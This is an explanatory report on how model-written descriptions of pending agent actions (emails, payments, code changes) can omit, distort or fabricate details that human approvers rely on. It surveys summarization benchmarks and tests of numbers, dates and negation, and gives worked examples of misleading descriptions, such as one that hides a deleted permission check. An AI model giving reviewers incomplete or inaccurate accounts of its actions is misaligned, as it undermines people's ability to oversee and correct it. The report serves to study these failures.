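# Omissions and fabrications when language models summarize emails, transactions and code changes

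## What a reviewer reads before an agent acts, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, also chooses actions, such as sending an email, scheduling a bank transfer or changing a program's source code. Developers often make the agent wait for a person's approval before it takes such an action. The reviewer decides from what is on the screen, which is often a sentence or two written by a language model. If that text omits a recipient or gives the wrong amount, the reviewer may approve something they would have refused.

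A *pending action* is one that an agent has prepared but that will not take effect until someone approves it. The *action record* is the exact data that the computer will execute: a function's name and inputs, the fields of a payment, or the changed lines of code. The *description* is the short text, usually written by a model, that tells a reviewer what the pending action will do. The *reviewer* is the person, or in some systems the model, that approves or refuses the action.

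### How an action comes to wait

A language model acts through tools, which are functions provided by the surrounding software. To use one, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments, such as an address and a message body, and the software runs the function with them. The call exists as data before the function runs, so the software can hold it for review.

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building agents on the company's Claude models, explains how tool use is approved. The developer writes a function that the agent software calls whenever Claude requests a tool that no rule has approved in advance. Execution pauses, with no time limit, until the function returns "allow" or "deny". The function receives the tool's name and arguments, and the developer decides how much of this to show the user. One sample program in the guide prints a shell command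 (a typed instruction to the operating system) with the model's description beneath it, and prints the raw arguments for every other tool. A shorter sample prints only the tool's name and asks whether to allow the action.

Many actions never reach a human reviewer. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can search and read files without asking, but it asks before it edits files or runs destructive commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, asks before it edits files outside the project folder or runs a command that needs the network, and it always asks before using a connected tool whose own description marks it as destructive. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does.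 Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask the user. According to Anthropic, in the "auto" mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier model reviews actions instead of the user.

### Where the text comes from

The text beside a pending action comes from one of three sources. A model can summarize the finished action record, the model proposing the action can generate a description of the intended action, or ordinary code can copy fields from the record into a fixed sentence template.

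Coding agents rely heavily on the acting model's own statement of what it intends to do. In Claude Code, a shell call contains the command and an optional `description` argument. Anthropic's example is the command `npm test` with the description "Run test suite". The model writes both in the same call, and the format requires only that the description be text. Claude Code's tools for writing and editing files have no such argument, so their records consist of a file path and the text itself. The acting model also writes the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before work begins. A plan states only intent, and the user has no record to compare it with because the actions it covers do not exist yet.

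Codex has a comparable argument, `justification`, which OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* defines as a one-sentence explanation of why the model wants to run a command. The model supplies it only when it asks to run the command outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that normally contains it. Such an explanation can leave out what else the command does. "Install the missing library so that the tests can run" would be a good justification for a command that also deletes a folder. Length limits also cause omissions. The shell tool of opencode, an open-source coding agent, asks the model to say what a command does in five to ten words, as a code change proposed by danielcherubini (2026) shows. A description that short will leave out part of a long command with several chained steps.

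The same products also use templates. *Chore: add cmd related info to exec approval request*, a change to Codex from January 2026, includes a sample approval request whose stated reason is the command followed by the words "requires approval by policy". The change fixed a bug that left the approval box empty because the request did not include the command in its own field. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for programs that display these requests, still lists both the reason and the command as optional. For network access requests, OpenAI tells developers to display the destination and not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview. One such approval can release several waiting requests to the same destination.

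Users have asked for summaries of a finished record. In *Add "Explain" to shell command approval*, a user of the code editor Cursor wanted a button inside the approval box that would explain the command, so they could stop approving "opaque one-liners". The user could already ask for an explanation in the chat window, but found that easy to miss when choosing between running and skipping. Summaries made from finished records are far more common outside approval boxes. A model that summarizes a news article or an email thread starts from a finished text, and most of the research on errors measures models doing this.

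Which errors are likely depends on how the description was produced. A model that summarizes a record can omit or garble details. A model's statement of intent can also match the model's plan but be wrong about what the command will do. Template code copies amounts exactly, but it prints only the fields its programmer chose, so any field the programmer forgot is missing every time.

The text and the record can also stop matching after the model has finished. One code sample in Anthropic's approval guide takes a command that the user has approved and changes its folder from `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox` before running it. The code copies all the other arguments unchanged, including the description, which therefore still describes the original command that never ran. This change is harmless, and even protective, but the same few lines could just as easily make a harmful one.

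The record also doesn't always show what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's developers have stored under the name "test". "Run test suite" is a reasonable description of the command, but it would be wrong if the script also uploads files. A reviewer who checks the description only against the record can miss this.

### Names for the errors

A *required field* is a detail the reviewer needs to judge the action, such as the recipient, the amount, the date or a condition. An *omission* is something in the source that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. A *distortion* is a detail from the source that the summary changes, for example by giving the wrong amount or dropping a "not". A *fabrication* is a statement in the summary that nothing in the source supports. For a description, the source is the action record.

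Two ratios turn these errors into scores:

- *Faithfulness* = statements in the summary that the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary.
- *Completeness* = key facts of the source that the summary contains ÷ all key facts of the source.

Faithfulness and completeness correspond to precision and recall in information retrieval, and they can vary independently. For example, a description consisting of one correct statement is perfectly faithful but may leave out almost everything.

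Older research on automatic summarization divides errors into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the source (roughly, distortions), and *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts (roughly, fabrications). This scheme doesn't cover omissions because it classifies only what the summary contains. A model could therefore score well on both kinds of error and still leave out the most important line.

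### Three worked examples

Dana asks an agent to send a client, Maria Lund, a revised quote. The agent prepares this email, with a copied recipient whom Dana never mentioned:

```
tool:        send_email
to:          maria.lund@norvik.example
cc:          tom.reyes@brightwell.example
subject:     Revised quote
body:        Hi Maria, here is the revised quote.
             The total is now €18,400. Best, Dana
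attachment:  quote_v3.pdf
```

The next record is a payment with a condition attached:

```
tool:        schedule_payment
payee:       Corvin Studios
account:     ending 4471
amount:      2,450.00 EUR
date:        15 March 2027
cancel_if:   invoice 881 has status "disputed"
```

The last example is a change to code. Programmers save their work in *commits*, each a set of changes to a project's files stored with a short message. A *diff* lists such changes line by line, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each new one. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a shared project, with a description for the people who will review it. This diff shortens a function that refunds an order, and in doing so deletes the test of whether the user has permission:

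```
 def refund(user, order):
-    if not user.can_refund(order):
-        raise PermissionError
-    amount = order.total
-    return gateway.refund(order.id, amount)
+    return gateway.refund(order.id, order.total)
```

Here are four descriptions of each record, one sound and three faulty.

| | Email | Payment | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Emails Maria Lund (norvik.example) the revised quote, quote_v3.pdf, with the new total of €18,400, and copies in Tom Reyes (brightwell.example). | Pays Corvin Studios (account ending 4471) €2,450.00 on 15 March 2027, unless invoice 881 is in dispute by then. | Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call and removes the check that the user may refund the order. |
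| Omission | Emails Maria Lund (norvik.example) the revised quote, quote_v3.pdf, with the new total of €18,400. | Pays Corvin Studios (account ending 4471) €2,450.00 on 15 March 2027. | Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call. |
| Distortion | Emails Maria Lund (norvik.example) the revised quote, quote_v3.pdf, with the new total of €18,400, and copies in Tom Reyes (norvik.example). | Pays Corvin Studios (account ending 4471) €2,540.00 on 15 March 2027, unless invoice 881 is in dispute by then. | Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call and simplifies the check that the user may refund the order. |
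| Fabrication | Emails Maria Lund (norvik.example) the revised quote, quote_v3.pdf, with the new total of €18,400, and copies in Tom Reyes (brightwell.example), as Maria asked. | Pays Corvin Studios (account ending 4471) €2,450.00 on 15 March 2027, unless invoice 881 is in dispute by then. The bank can reverse the payment within 24 hours. | Puts `order.total` directly into the refund call and removes the check that the user may refund the order, which the payment gateway repeats. |

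The distorted email changes one word, which makes Tom Reyes look like Maria's colleague instead of an outsider. The faulty descriptions in the code example are cases of *message-code inconsistency*, a mismatch between a commit message or pull request description and what the code change does.

The payment has five required fields: payee, account, amount, date and condition. The description with the omission contains four statements, all supported, so it scores 4/4 for faithfulness and 4/5 for completeness. The description with the distorted amount scores 4/5 on both. The one with the invented promise of a reversal scores 5/6 for faithfulness and 5/5 for completeness. These scores weight all five fields equally, but a reviewer would not. Omitting the account number may not matter to someone who pays Corvin Studios every month, while omitting the condition could lead them to pay a disputed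 bill.

That missing condition is also hard to classify. Read strictly, "Pays Corvin Studios €2,450.00 on 15 March 2027" presents a conditional payment as certain, so an annotator could reasonably call it false rather than just incomplete. One study might therefore count the description as an omission and another as a distortion, and their rates of each error would not be comparable without checking the annotation rules.

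Fabrications raise a different difficulty because they can be true. In an earlier message that the agent read, Maria may well have asked for Tom to get a copy, but the action record doesn't show this. Someone who checks the description against the record alone must count "as Maria asked" as unsupported, even though the earlier messages might support it. Statements of intent contain many such reasons, so any measurement of them depends on what counts as the source.

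### True sentences that mislead

Every statement in the email description with the omission is correct. The message does go to Maria Lund, with that attachment and that total. But Dana would wrongly believe it goes only to Maria, because people assume a list of recipients is complete. A colleague who wrote the same description knowing that Tom was also a recipient would be hiding something.

Vague wording can do the same damage. "Shortens `refund()` by three lines" is accurate but doesn't help a reviewer judge the change. "Schedules the Corvin Studios payment for 15 March" omits the amount, so readers assume the one they expect instead of checking it. Dana might have noticed a wrong total, but can't tell from the summary that a recipient is missing, because it describes the email to Maria that Dana expected.

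To find omissions, a reviewer has to start with a list of required fields and check that the description includes each one. Comparing each sentence of the description with the record will not find them. The list for a payment is short and much the same each time, but for a code change, somebody has to read the diff to know what belongs on the list.

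## How often models omit or invent in summaries of ordinary text

Researchers usually measure omissions and fabrications with benchmarks, in which many models summarize a fixed collection of texts and people or other models check the summaries. The texts are news articles, meeting transcripts, chats and reports. None of them is a pending action, but the summaries contain the same kinds of errors, and the largest samples include tens of thousands of summaries.

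### How a benchmark scores a summary

To score faithfulness, the marker splits a summary into *atomic facts*, statements too small to divide further, and calculates the share that the source supports. To score completeness, the marker takes a list of the source's *key facts*, the ones a good summary should contain, and calculates the share that appear in the summary.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven key facts for a chat between Pat and Bart. Here is an invented summary of that chat: "Pat has an unexpected work project to finish and will arrive by train tomorrow morning. Bart will take the day off to unlock the door."

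| Key fact | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| Pat has an unexpected work project to finish. | Yes |
| Pat will arrive the next morning. | Yes |
| Bart agrees to unlock the door for Pat. | Yes |
| Bart can work from home in the morning. | No |
| Pat is not a painter. | No |
| Pat is working on a stage project. | No |
| Pat intends to travel by train. | Yes |

The summary contains four of the seven key facts, so its completeness is 4/7, or 57%. It makes five statements, about the project, the arrival time, the train, the door and the day off. The chat supports all but the last, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 80%. Deleting the words "take the day off to" would raise faithfulness to 100% and leave completeness at 57%.

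The day off could be a distortion of the fact that Bart was working from home, or it could be a pure fabrication. The faithfulness score doesn't separate the two, so when a model scores 95% on a benchmark, the other 5% of its statements are an unknown mix of distortions and fabrications.

### Twenty-eight models and 1,800 conversations

Zhou and colleagues took 300 conversations from each of six settings: everyday chats, media interviews, film and television scripts, customer service, medical consultations and meetings. The conversations ran from 128 to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each of 28 models summarized all 1,800 conversations, producing 50,400 summaries. The models were asked only to summarize the conversation, with no length, reader or purpose specified.

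Models also did most of the marking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted key facts from each conversation, then reviewed its list and rejected those it judged inessential. Four of the researchers checked the rejected facts and restored those they all thought were key. This produced 27,631 key facts, about 15 per conversation. Gemini had picked 94% of them without human review. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the summaries into about 1.1 million atomic facts and did the checking for both scores. None of the marking models was among the 28 tested.

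The researchers sorted the 28 by size and by whether they reason, meaning that they generate working text before the answer. "Small" models have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or are a company's lightweight version. Averaging the models' overall scores within each group gives:

| Group | Models | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, reasoning | 7 | 70.6% | 95.3% |
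| Small, reasoning | 7 | 60.8% | 93.9% |
| Large, non-reasoning | 6 | 58.8% | 95.5% |
| Small, non-reasoning | 8 | 51.4% | 94.6% |

So the average model left out between 30% and 50% of the key facts, and about one statement in twenty lacked support. Models differed far more in completeness than in faithfulness. Completeness ranged from 42.2% for GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, to 81.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, while faithfulness ranged from 91.0% to 96.4%. The models date from June 2024 to November 2025, and newer ones may do better on both scores.

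Reasoning made summaries more complete but not more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, covered 71.7% of key facts, against 60.1% for its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3, but was slightly less faithful, at 95.7% against 96.2%. Because those two models also differ in other ways, a cleaner comparison comes from three other models, each tested with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised their completeness by 4 to 6 percentage points and either left faithfulness unchanged or lowered it by less than half a point. More reasoning wasn't reliably better, either. GPT-5-nano generated the most reasoning text of any model but ranked in the middle or lower for faithfulness.

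Larger models produced more complete and more faithful summaries. Among reasoning models, the large ones covered about 10 points more of the key facts than the small ones and were slightly more faithful. A small model with reasoning was about as complete as a large one without it.

The setting also affected completeness and faithfulness differently. In meetings, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, models left out the most or nearly the most, but what they included was nearly always supported. Everyday chats averaged only 215 tokens, and models covered them fairly well, but faithfulness was usually lowest there. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 36.5% for completeness and 97.6% for faithfulness on meetings, compared with 74.1% and 93.9% on chats. Zhou and colleagues attribute the chat errors to informal, open-ended talk.

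Missing a key fact sometimes doesn't matter. The key facts for the chat above include "Pat is not a painter", and those for one design meeting include the animal that each participant drew. These count as much as a price or a deadline. Completeness also falls when a summary is short. Zhou and colleagues ran the human-written summaries that came with their datasets through the same process, and these covered only 39.1% of the key facts overall and 15.1% in meetings. In one of the meeting datasets, the human summaries average 106 tokens for transcripts of nearly 10,000, so their writers can't have been trying to cover twenty separate facts. The completeness figures are therefore better for comparing models under the same instruction than for estimating how often a reader misses something they needed.

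### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara makes software that answers questions by retrieving relevant documents from a customer's own collection and then having a model write an answer from them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* treats summarizing as a test of the second step. The company also publishes a widely used leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain a *hallucination*, the usual word in AI research for both distortions and fabrications.

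Each model on the leaderboard summarizes the same set of articles. A scoring model called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which Vectara trained on datasets from earlier research into summary errors, then compares each summary with its article and gives it a score. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes this score as a probability, with 0 indicating hallucination and 1 indicating consistency with the source. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and a model's published rate is the percentage of its summaries that do. A summary with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, if both score below 0.5. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count against it, so Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate.

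Until late 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used short articles. Its August 2025 edition used 1,000 documents, mainly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored the 831 that every model had summarized. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 1.4%, GPT-4o 1.5% and xAI's Grok 4 4.8%. The leading models' rates were so close that the ranking no longer separated them.

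Vectara then switched to about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. It classes about half of them as highly complex. One example, from a signal-processing chip's manual, explains which pins determine how the device starts up. Rates for the leading models rose sharply. When Vectara launched the new leaderboard, soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all above 10%.

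The difficulty of the articles explains at least part of the rise. Within the new set, Vectara found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles. Counting whole summaries probably adds to the effect, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. The new instructions allow a summary to be up to 20% as long as its article, so a model can write 2,000 words about a 10,000-word article, compared with the 60 to 120 words typical of the old test. The instructions also changed in other ways, such as adding a rule against inferring anything, so the articles may not account for the whole difference.

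The rise also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3%, while GPT-5's rose from 1.4% at high reasoning effort (4.9% at minimal effort) to over 10%. A model's rank on short news stories was evidently a poor predictor of its rank on long technical text.

Vectara has a commercial interest in its leaderboard. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, an earlier version of the scoring model also powered a feature of the company's main product. In August 2025 one of Vectara's own language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. The new articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models for the test but also prevents outsiders from rerunning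 it.

### Why published rates disagree

Published error rates for GPT-4o vary widely. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate more than nine times the one Vectara reports for the same model. The study tested GPT-4o and seven other models on 150 documents, including news, medical papers and meetings, and had people mark the summaries sentence by sentence.

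| Source | What counts as one error | Who judges | GPT-4o's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, August 2025 | A summary scoring below 0.5 | HHEM | 1.5% of summaries |
| Zhou and colleagues | An unsupported atomic fact | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% of facts |
| Min and colleagues | A sentence containing an error | Three crowdworkers, with help from models | 13.9% of sentences |

Much of the gap between the last two rows could come from counting errors per fact in one and per sentence in the other. If 3.7% of facts are wrong, errors are independent and each sentence holds four facts, then 1 − 0.963⁴, or 14%, of sentences will contain an error, which is almost exactly the rate Min and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the documents and judges were different and four facts per sentence is an assumption, but it shows that two rates this far apart can describe the same performance.

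By the same arithmetic, Vectara's old figure of 1.5% looks strangely low. The summaries in the 28-model study averaged about 22 facts, and at an error rate of 3.7% per fact, 56% of summaries that long would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, which lowers the percentage, and Vectara's summaries were short, but neither seems enough to bring it down to 1.5%. Vectara's articles were also easier, and HHEM was probably more lenient. It gives a whole summary one score, which may well stay above 0.5 despite a wrong detail that a fact-by-fact check would catch.

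Strictness also depends on what a benchmark accepts as support. Zhou and colleagues told their judge to accept a statement if it appears explicitly in the conversation or if a reader could infer it. If an email reads "see you after the holidays, on the 6th", their rule would probably allow the summary "they will meet in January", but Vectara's instructions to models, which forbid inference, would not.

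Longer sources can lower the share of facts in a summary that are unsupported while raising the share of summaries that contain an error. Vectara found more hallucinated summaries among longer articles, whereas in the 28-model study summaries of long meetings were among the most faithful. In GPT-4o's summaries, 6.1% of facts were unsupported for chats and 2.4% for meetings. If a chat summary has 12 facts and a meeting summary has 40, and errors are again assumed to be independent, 53% of the chat summaries and 62% of the meeting summaries would contain an error.

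Human judges also disagree. Min and colleagues measured how consistently their three annotators agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For English texts, agreement was 0.77 on whether a summary contained a key fact but only 0.55 on whether a sentence was faithful. Help from models can also mislead annotators. In an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, annotators saw a single model's verdict before giving their own. When two experts rechecked a sample, 95% of the annotators' mistakes matched the model's verdict. Min and colleagues instead had one model argue that a sentence was faithful and another that it wasn't, with a third reviewing the arguments. On samples that the experts relabeled, this raised the annotators' accuracy from 80% to 93%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful sentences. When a model judges alone, the measured rate also depends on the judge's reliability,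 which varies a good deal between models.

The language of the source also affects faithfulness and completeness. When Min and colleagues translated the same documents into Chinese, the average faithfulness of the three open-weight models (those anyone can download) fell from 86% to 79%, and their average completeness fell from 42% to 33%.

### Low fabrication with many omissions

None of these adjustments would turn a fabrication rate into an omission rate. On meetings, Zhou and colleagues found these scores for three of their models:

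| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 36.5% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 96.9% | 19.2% |

Three models were nearly identical in faithfulness, but one left out about a fifth of the key facts and another left out about four fifths.

Vectara's leaderboard doesn't measure completeness, and its method may reward omissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the new leaderboard, covered 57.1% of key facts in the 28-model study. GPT-5, whose hallucination rate on the leaderboard was more than three times as high, covered 81.7% and was slightly more faithful per statement (96.4% against 95.6%). This may be because a model that includes more has more chances to make an error, and a single error can be enough for the whole summary to count as a hallucination. That is only a guess, since the two tests used different texts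 and judges, but it would be risky to choose a model for approval screens from the leaderboard alone.

Researchers have studied fabrication far more than omission. *Dont ignore omissions!*, by Reiter, reports a quick search of the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language processing. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the counts were 64 and 1. The ratio of "hallucination" to "omission" papers was only about 5 to 1 in an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, so the imbalance seems to have grown. The search overstates the neglect somewhat because papers on omission often use other words. Min and colleagues, for example, presented their completeness scores at the same ACL conference. But differences in wording can't fully account for a gap of 160 papers to 1.

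The imbalance exists even though methods for checking summaries against a list of required content go back to the Pyramid technique of 2004, according to Reiter. In the following years, researchers working mainly on news often scored a summary by how closely its wording matched one written by a person. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can reward a model for resembling a human-written summary that is itself incomplete. The older news summarizers were also much weaker. Min and colleagues found that 78% of the sentences from one of them, BART, were faithful and that it covered 25% of the key facts. Three commercial models from 2024 scored 86–89% on faithfulness and 50–55% on coverage.

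Reiter thinks omissions get less attention partly because they are harder to detect. Finding them requires knowing what the reader wants, which isn't needed to check a statement against its source. Reiter suggests asking experts in the subject what should have been included. He cites a study of 100 medical cases in which models gave advice that could cause serious harm in 23% of cases, and 76% of those failures were omissions. The study tested recommendations, so its percentages don't directly apply to summaries.

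A template can replace some of the expert's work. Min and colleagues drew up five to seven categories of key fact for each type of document. The categories for travel and restaurant bookings include the price, the time, the place and whether the booking went through. Two language-processing specialists compared lists of key facts made with and without these categories, and preferred the ones made with them 75% of the time.

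## Controlled tests of numbers, dates, negations, names and conditions

An overall error rate can hide a high rate for one kind of detail. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If one sentence in a hundred gave a drug dose, a model could get every dose wrong and its overall error rate could still look low. Someone who approves payments therefore needs to know what share of the amounts are wrong.

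### Two ways to test for one kind of error

A random sample of summaries may contain very few lost negations or swapped names, so researchers have to make such errors more common to study them. Some write source texts that are easy to summarize wrongly, while others insert errors into accurate summaries.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, took the first approach. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, had a language model write 200 fictional finance texts of about 500 words each. The instructions for each text named one of ten errors and listed features likely to provoke it:

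| Error | What the source text contains to provoke it |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | Three or more similar companies or people, with their figures interleaved |
| Numerical error | At least eight figures, some nearly equal, such as 3.2% and 3.7% |
| Negation flip | Negations deep in subordinate clauses, near a positive statement on a related topic |
| Temporal confusion | Events out of order, with several dates and words such as "previously" |
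| Causal fabrication | Two related events with no stated causal link |
| Unsupported inference | Raw data without any conclusions |
| Detail fabrication | Deliberate gaps, such as "a major US bank" |
| Merged claims | Similar statements in adjacent sentences, for example about offices in two cities |
| Omitted qualifiers | Heavy hedging, such as "subject to regulatory approval" |
| Over-generalization | Claims limited to one region, period or group of clients |

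Another set of instructions called for plain, easy texts as a control. Four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B) summarized the texts, and GPT-4.1 compared the summaries with their sources and with lists of key facts. It judged each summary twice, and a summary counted as containing a hallucination if GPT-4.1 found one either time. The judging produced valid labels for 171 of the 200 texts.

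Under this scheme, a dropped qualifier counts as a hallucination, so the judge would probably mark the payment description as false, not just incomplete, because it omits the dispute condition.

Pawar and colleagues used the summaries to test detection methods and don't report how often the models made each error. Those rates would have overstated errors on ordinary texts, because the sources were designed to cause mistakes, but they could have shown whether a model drops negations more often than it swaps names.

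Some detectors have a model answer the same prompt several times, on the theory that invented content will vary between answers. Pawar and colleagues collected ten summaries of each text and grouped them by meaning. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten fell into a single group, so the grouping showed no variation that could reveal the error. The models may have repeated the same mistake, but the grouping is too coarse to be sure. It compares the general meaning of whole summaries, and a summary with one wrong digit means almost the same as a correct one.

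*LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of long fiction, uses the second approach for part of its data. The researchers extracted names, organizations and numbers from human-written summaries, then had three models rewrite the summaries to include one or more of eight types of error, among them wrong numbers, reversed logic and wrong times. The test set has 300 summaries with hallucinations and 300 without, and the eight types are about equally common. Because the researchers chose those proportions, the proportions don't show how often a model gets a number wrong. Planted errors, whether in *LongNovel* or in commit messages, can measure only how well a checker finds them. *LongNovel* also includes errors that GPT-4o and two other models made on their own, but because the test set is balanced, it can't show how common those were either.

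### Numbers and units

Professional linguists checked 1,479 summaries that five models from 2023 wrote of interviews and city council meetings for *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024). One summary gave the planned job cuts at General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler as 300,000 in total. The interview gave 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which makes 100,000. The model added the three numbers incorrectly rather than miscopying one of them.

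The difference between copying and calculating also shows up in *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of models on financial questions. When Mistral-7B, a small, older model, had to give the current share prices of ten companies from memory, its answers were off by 210% on average. With the prices in the prompt, it got all ten exactly right. But on calculations such as profit margins and yearly changes, it was right only 29% of the time. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, got 72% right. Whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, turning −11.30 into 11.30, which a reader would take for a rise instead of a fall.

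One remedy is to do the arithmetic before giving the numbers to the model. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes experiments from autumn 2023 in which ordinary code calculated each share's daily change and put it into a sentence, including the word "increase" or "decrease". A GPT model then summarized the sentences and invented no figures for any of the six companies tested. The paper's explanation is that a model given a raw row of prices must interpret each column, choose the relevant ones and calculate the change before it can write anything. Six companies is a tiny sample, but the explanation fits the results of *FinVeriQA*.

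None of this shows how often a recent model miscopies a number into a summary. The closest figure comes from *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, in which raters noted one case of misreported vital signs in a model's summaries of 31 calls about moving heart attack patients between hospitals.

For a payment of €2,450.00 to one payee, the model only has to copy the amount, so the risk of error is probably low. The risk rises when the description includes a figure that the action record doesn't contain, such as the total of three payments or the percentage by which a new quote exceeds the old one. The model may also have to convert units. Some payment systems store amounts in cents, so the record would contain `245000`, and copying that number as euros would overstate the payment a hundredfold. The tests above don't cover this kind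 of conversion.

### Dates and the order of events

In the study of hospital calls, 2 of the 31 summaries (6.5%) listed events in the wrong order. With so few summaries, the true rate could be from about 2% to 21%. The raters thought the model had trouble with both clock times and relative times.

People on the phone rarely tell a story in order, so a summarizer has to rebuild the sequence from phrases like "before that". Pawar and colleagues use the same idea in their instructions for provoking temporal confusion, which call for events out of sequence and for actions that someone planned, postponed, completed or reversed at different times. Without error rates from that study, though, this explanation for temporal confusion remains a plausible guess.

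A wrong date can also be hard to notice. Pawar and colleagues used a quiz on finance and law alongside their summaries. The correct answer to one question was December 15, 2022, but a model answered December 15, 2021. The model was working from memory, so this is weak evidence about summarizing, but a reviewer could easily overlook the same error in a payment date.

Most action records contain one date or none, so the order of dates matters less than their format. The date `03/04/2027` means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and a model that writes out the month has to pick one. Relative dates can become outdated because an approval request can wait indefinitely. A description such as "sends the invoice tomorrow" may no longer be correct when the reviewer reads it.

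### Negation

Recent tests of negation found some high error rates, but they tested question answering, not summarizing. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did to the question without "not", which here is "Madrid".

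Yoon and colleagues also found components inside the models that respond to negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting another likely answer from the same category, such as "Paris". They reduced the failures by training models to shift their preferences further when the models had been more confident of the original answer. So the failures probably occur because a strongly learned answer survives the suppression.

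Models do far better at translation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested kept negations almost perfectly for most languages. Chinese appeared to be an exception, mainly because the researchers' filter looked for words such as "not". Of the Chinese-to-English translations that the filter rejected, 89.8% used an opposite instead, such as "unclear" for "not clear". An automatic check of descriptions that searched for the word "not" would wrongly reject such wording too.

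These results are compatible. A translator can carry the "not" over from the source, whereas someone answering a question has to work out what it rules out. A summary that stays close to the wording of its source probably resembles translation, and one that restates the consequences resembles question answering. The deleted line in Dana's refund code is a case of the second kind:

```
if not user.can_refund(order):
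    raise PermissionError
```

A model can describe this as "stops users who may not refund the order" by following the code almost word for word. The description "only lets authorized users refund the order" is easier to read, but the model has to reverse the condition to write it.

Models' accuracy also depends on the form of the negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), it differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation used a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". The paper also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun that is closer to what agents do. Open-source models endorsed a forbidden action 77% of the time when the prompt forbade it with a simple negation, and 100% of the time when the negation was compound.

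None of these studies measures how often a model loses or reverses a negation when it summarizes. The true rate is almost certainly far below the 37–71% figure, since summaries would be unusable if these errors were that common. The translation results also suggest that the rate is low, though how low is unclear.

### Who did what to whom

A summary can contain the right names and facts but match them wrongly. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that "the current fleet" was over budget and overdue. In the source, the fleet meant to replace it had those problems. In email, the equivalent error is mixing up the sender and the receiver.

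*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* is one of the few studies to break down hallucinations by kind of detail. It tested small models on reports of an operation that removes blood clots from the brain after a stroke. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. The wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and the wrong reopened vessel for another 31%. The researchers think the models made these errors because the reports often repeat "left", "right" and the names of vessels, and because vessel segments have many similar labels, such as M1, A1 and P2. Pawar and colleagues used the same principle when they filled their texts with similar company names. Such small models are a poor guide to the best current ones, but the pattern may well carry over, because the confusion comes from the source text.

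For summaries of conversations, *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) distinguishes between attributing a statement to the wrong speaker, distorting a speaker's viewpoint and putting turns in the wrong order. It reports how well GPT-5 and other models detect these errors. GPT-5 was very good at detecting distorted viewpoints and somewhat worse at detecting misattributed statements.

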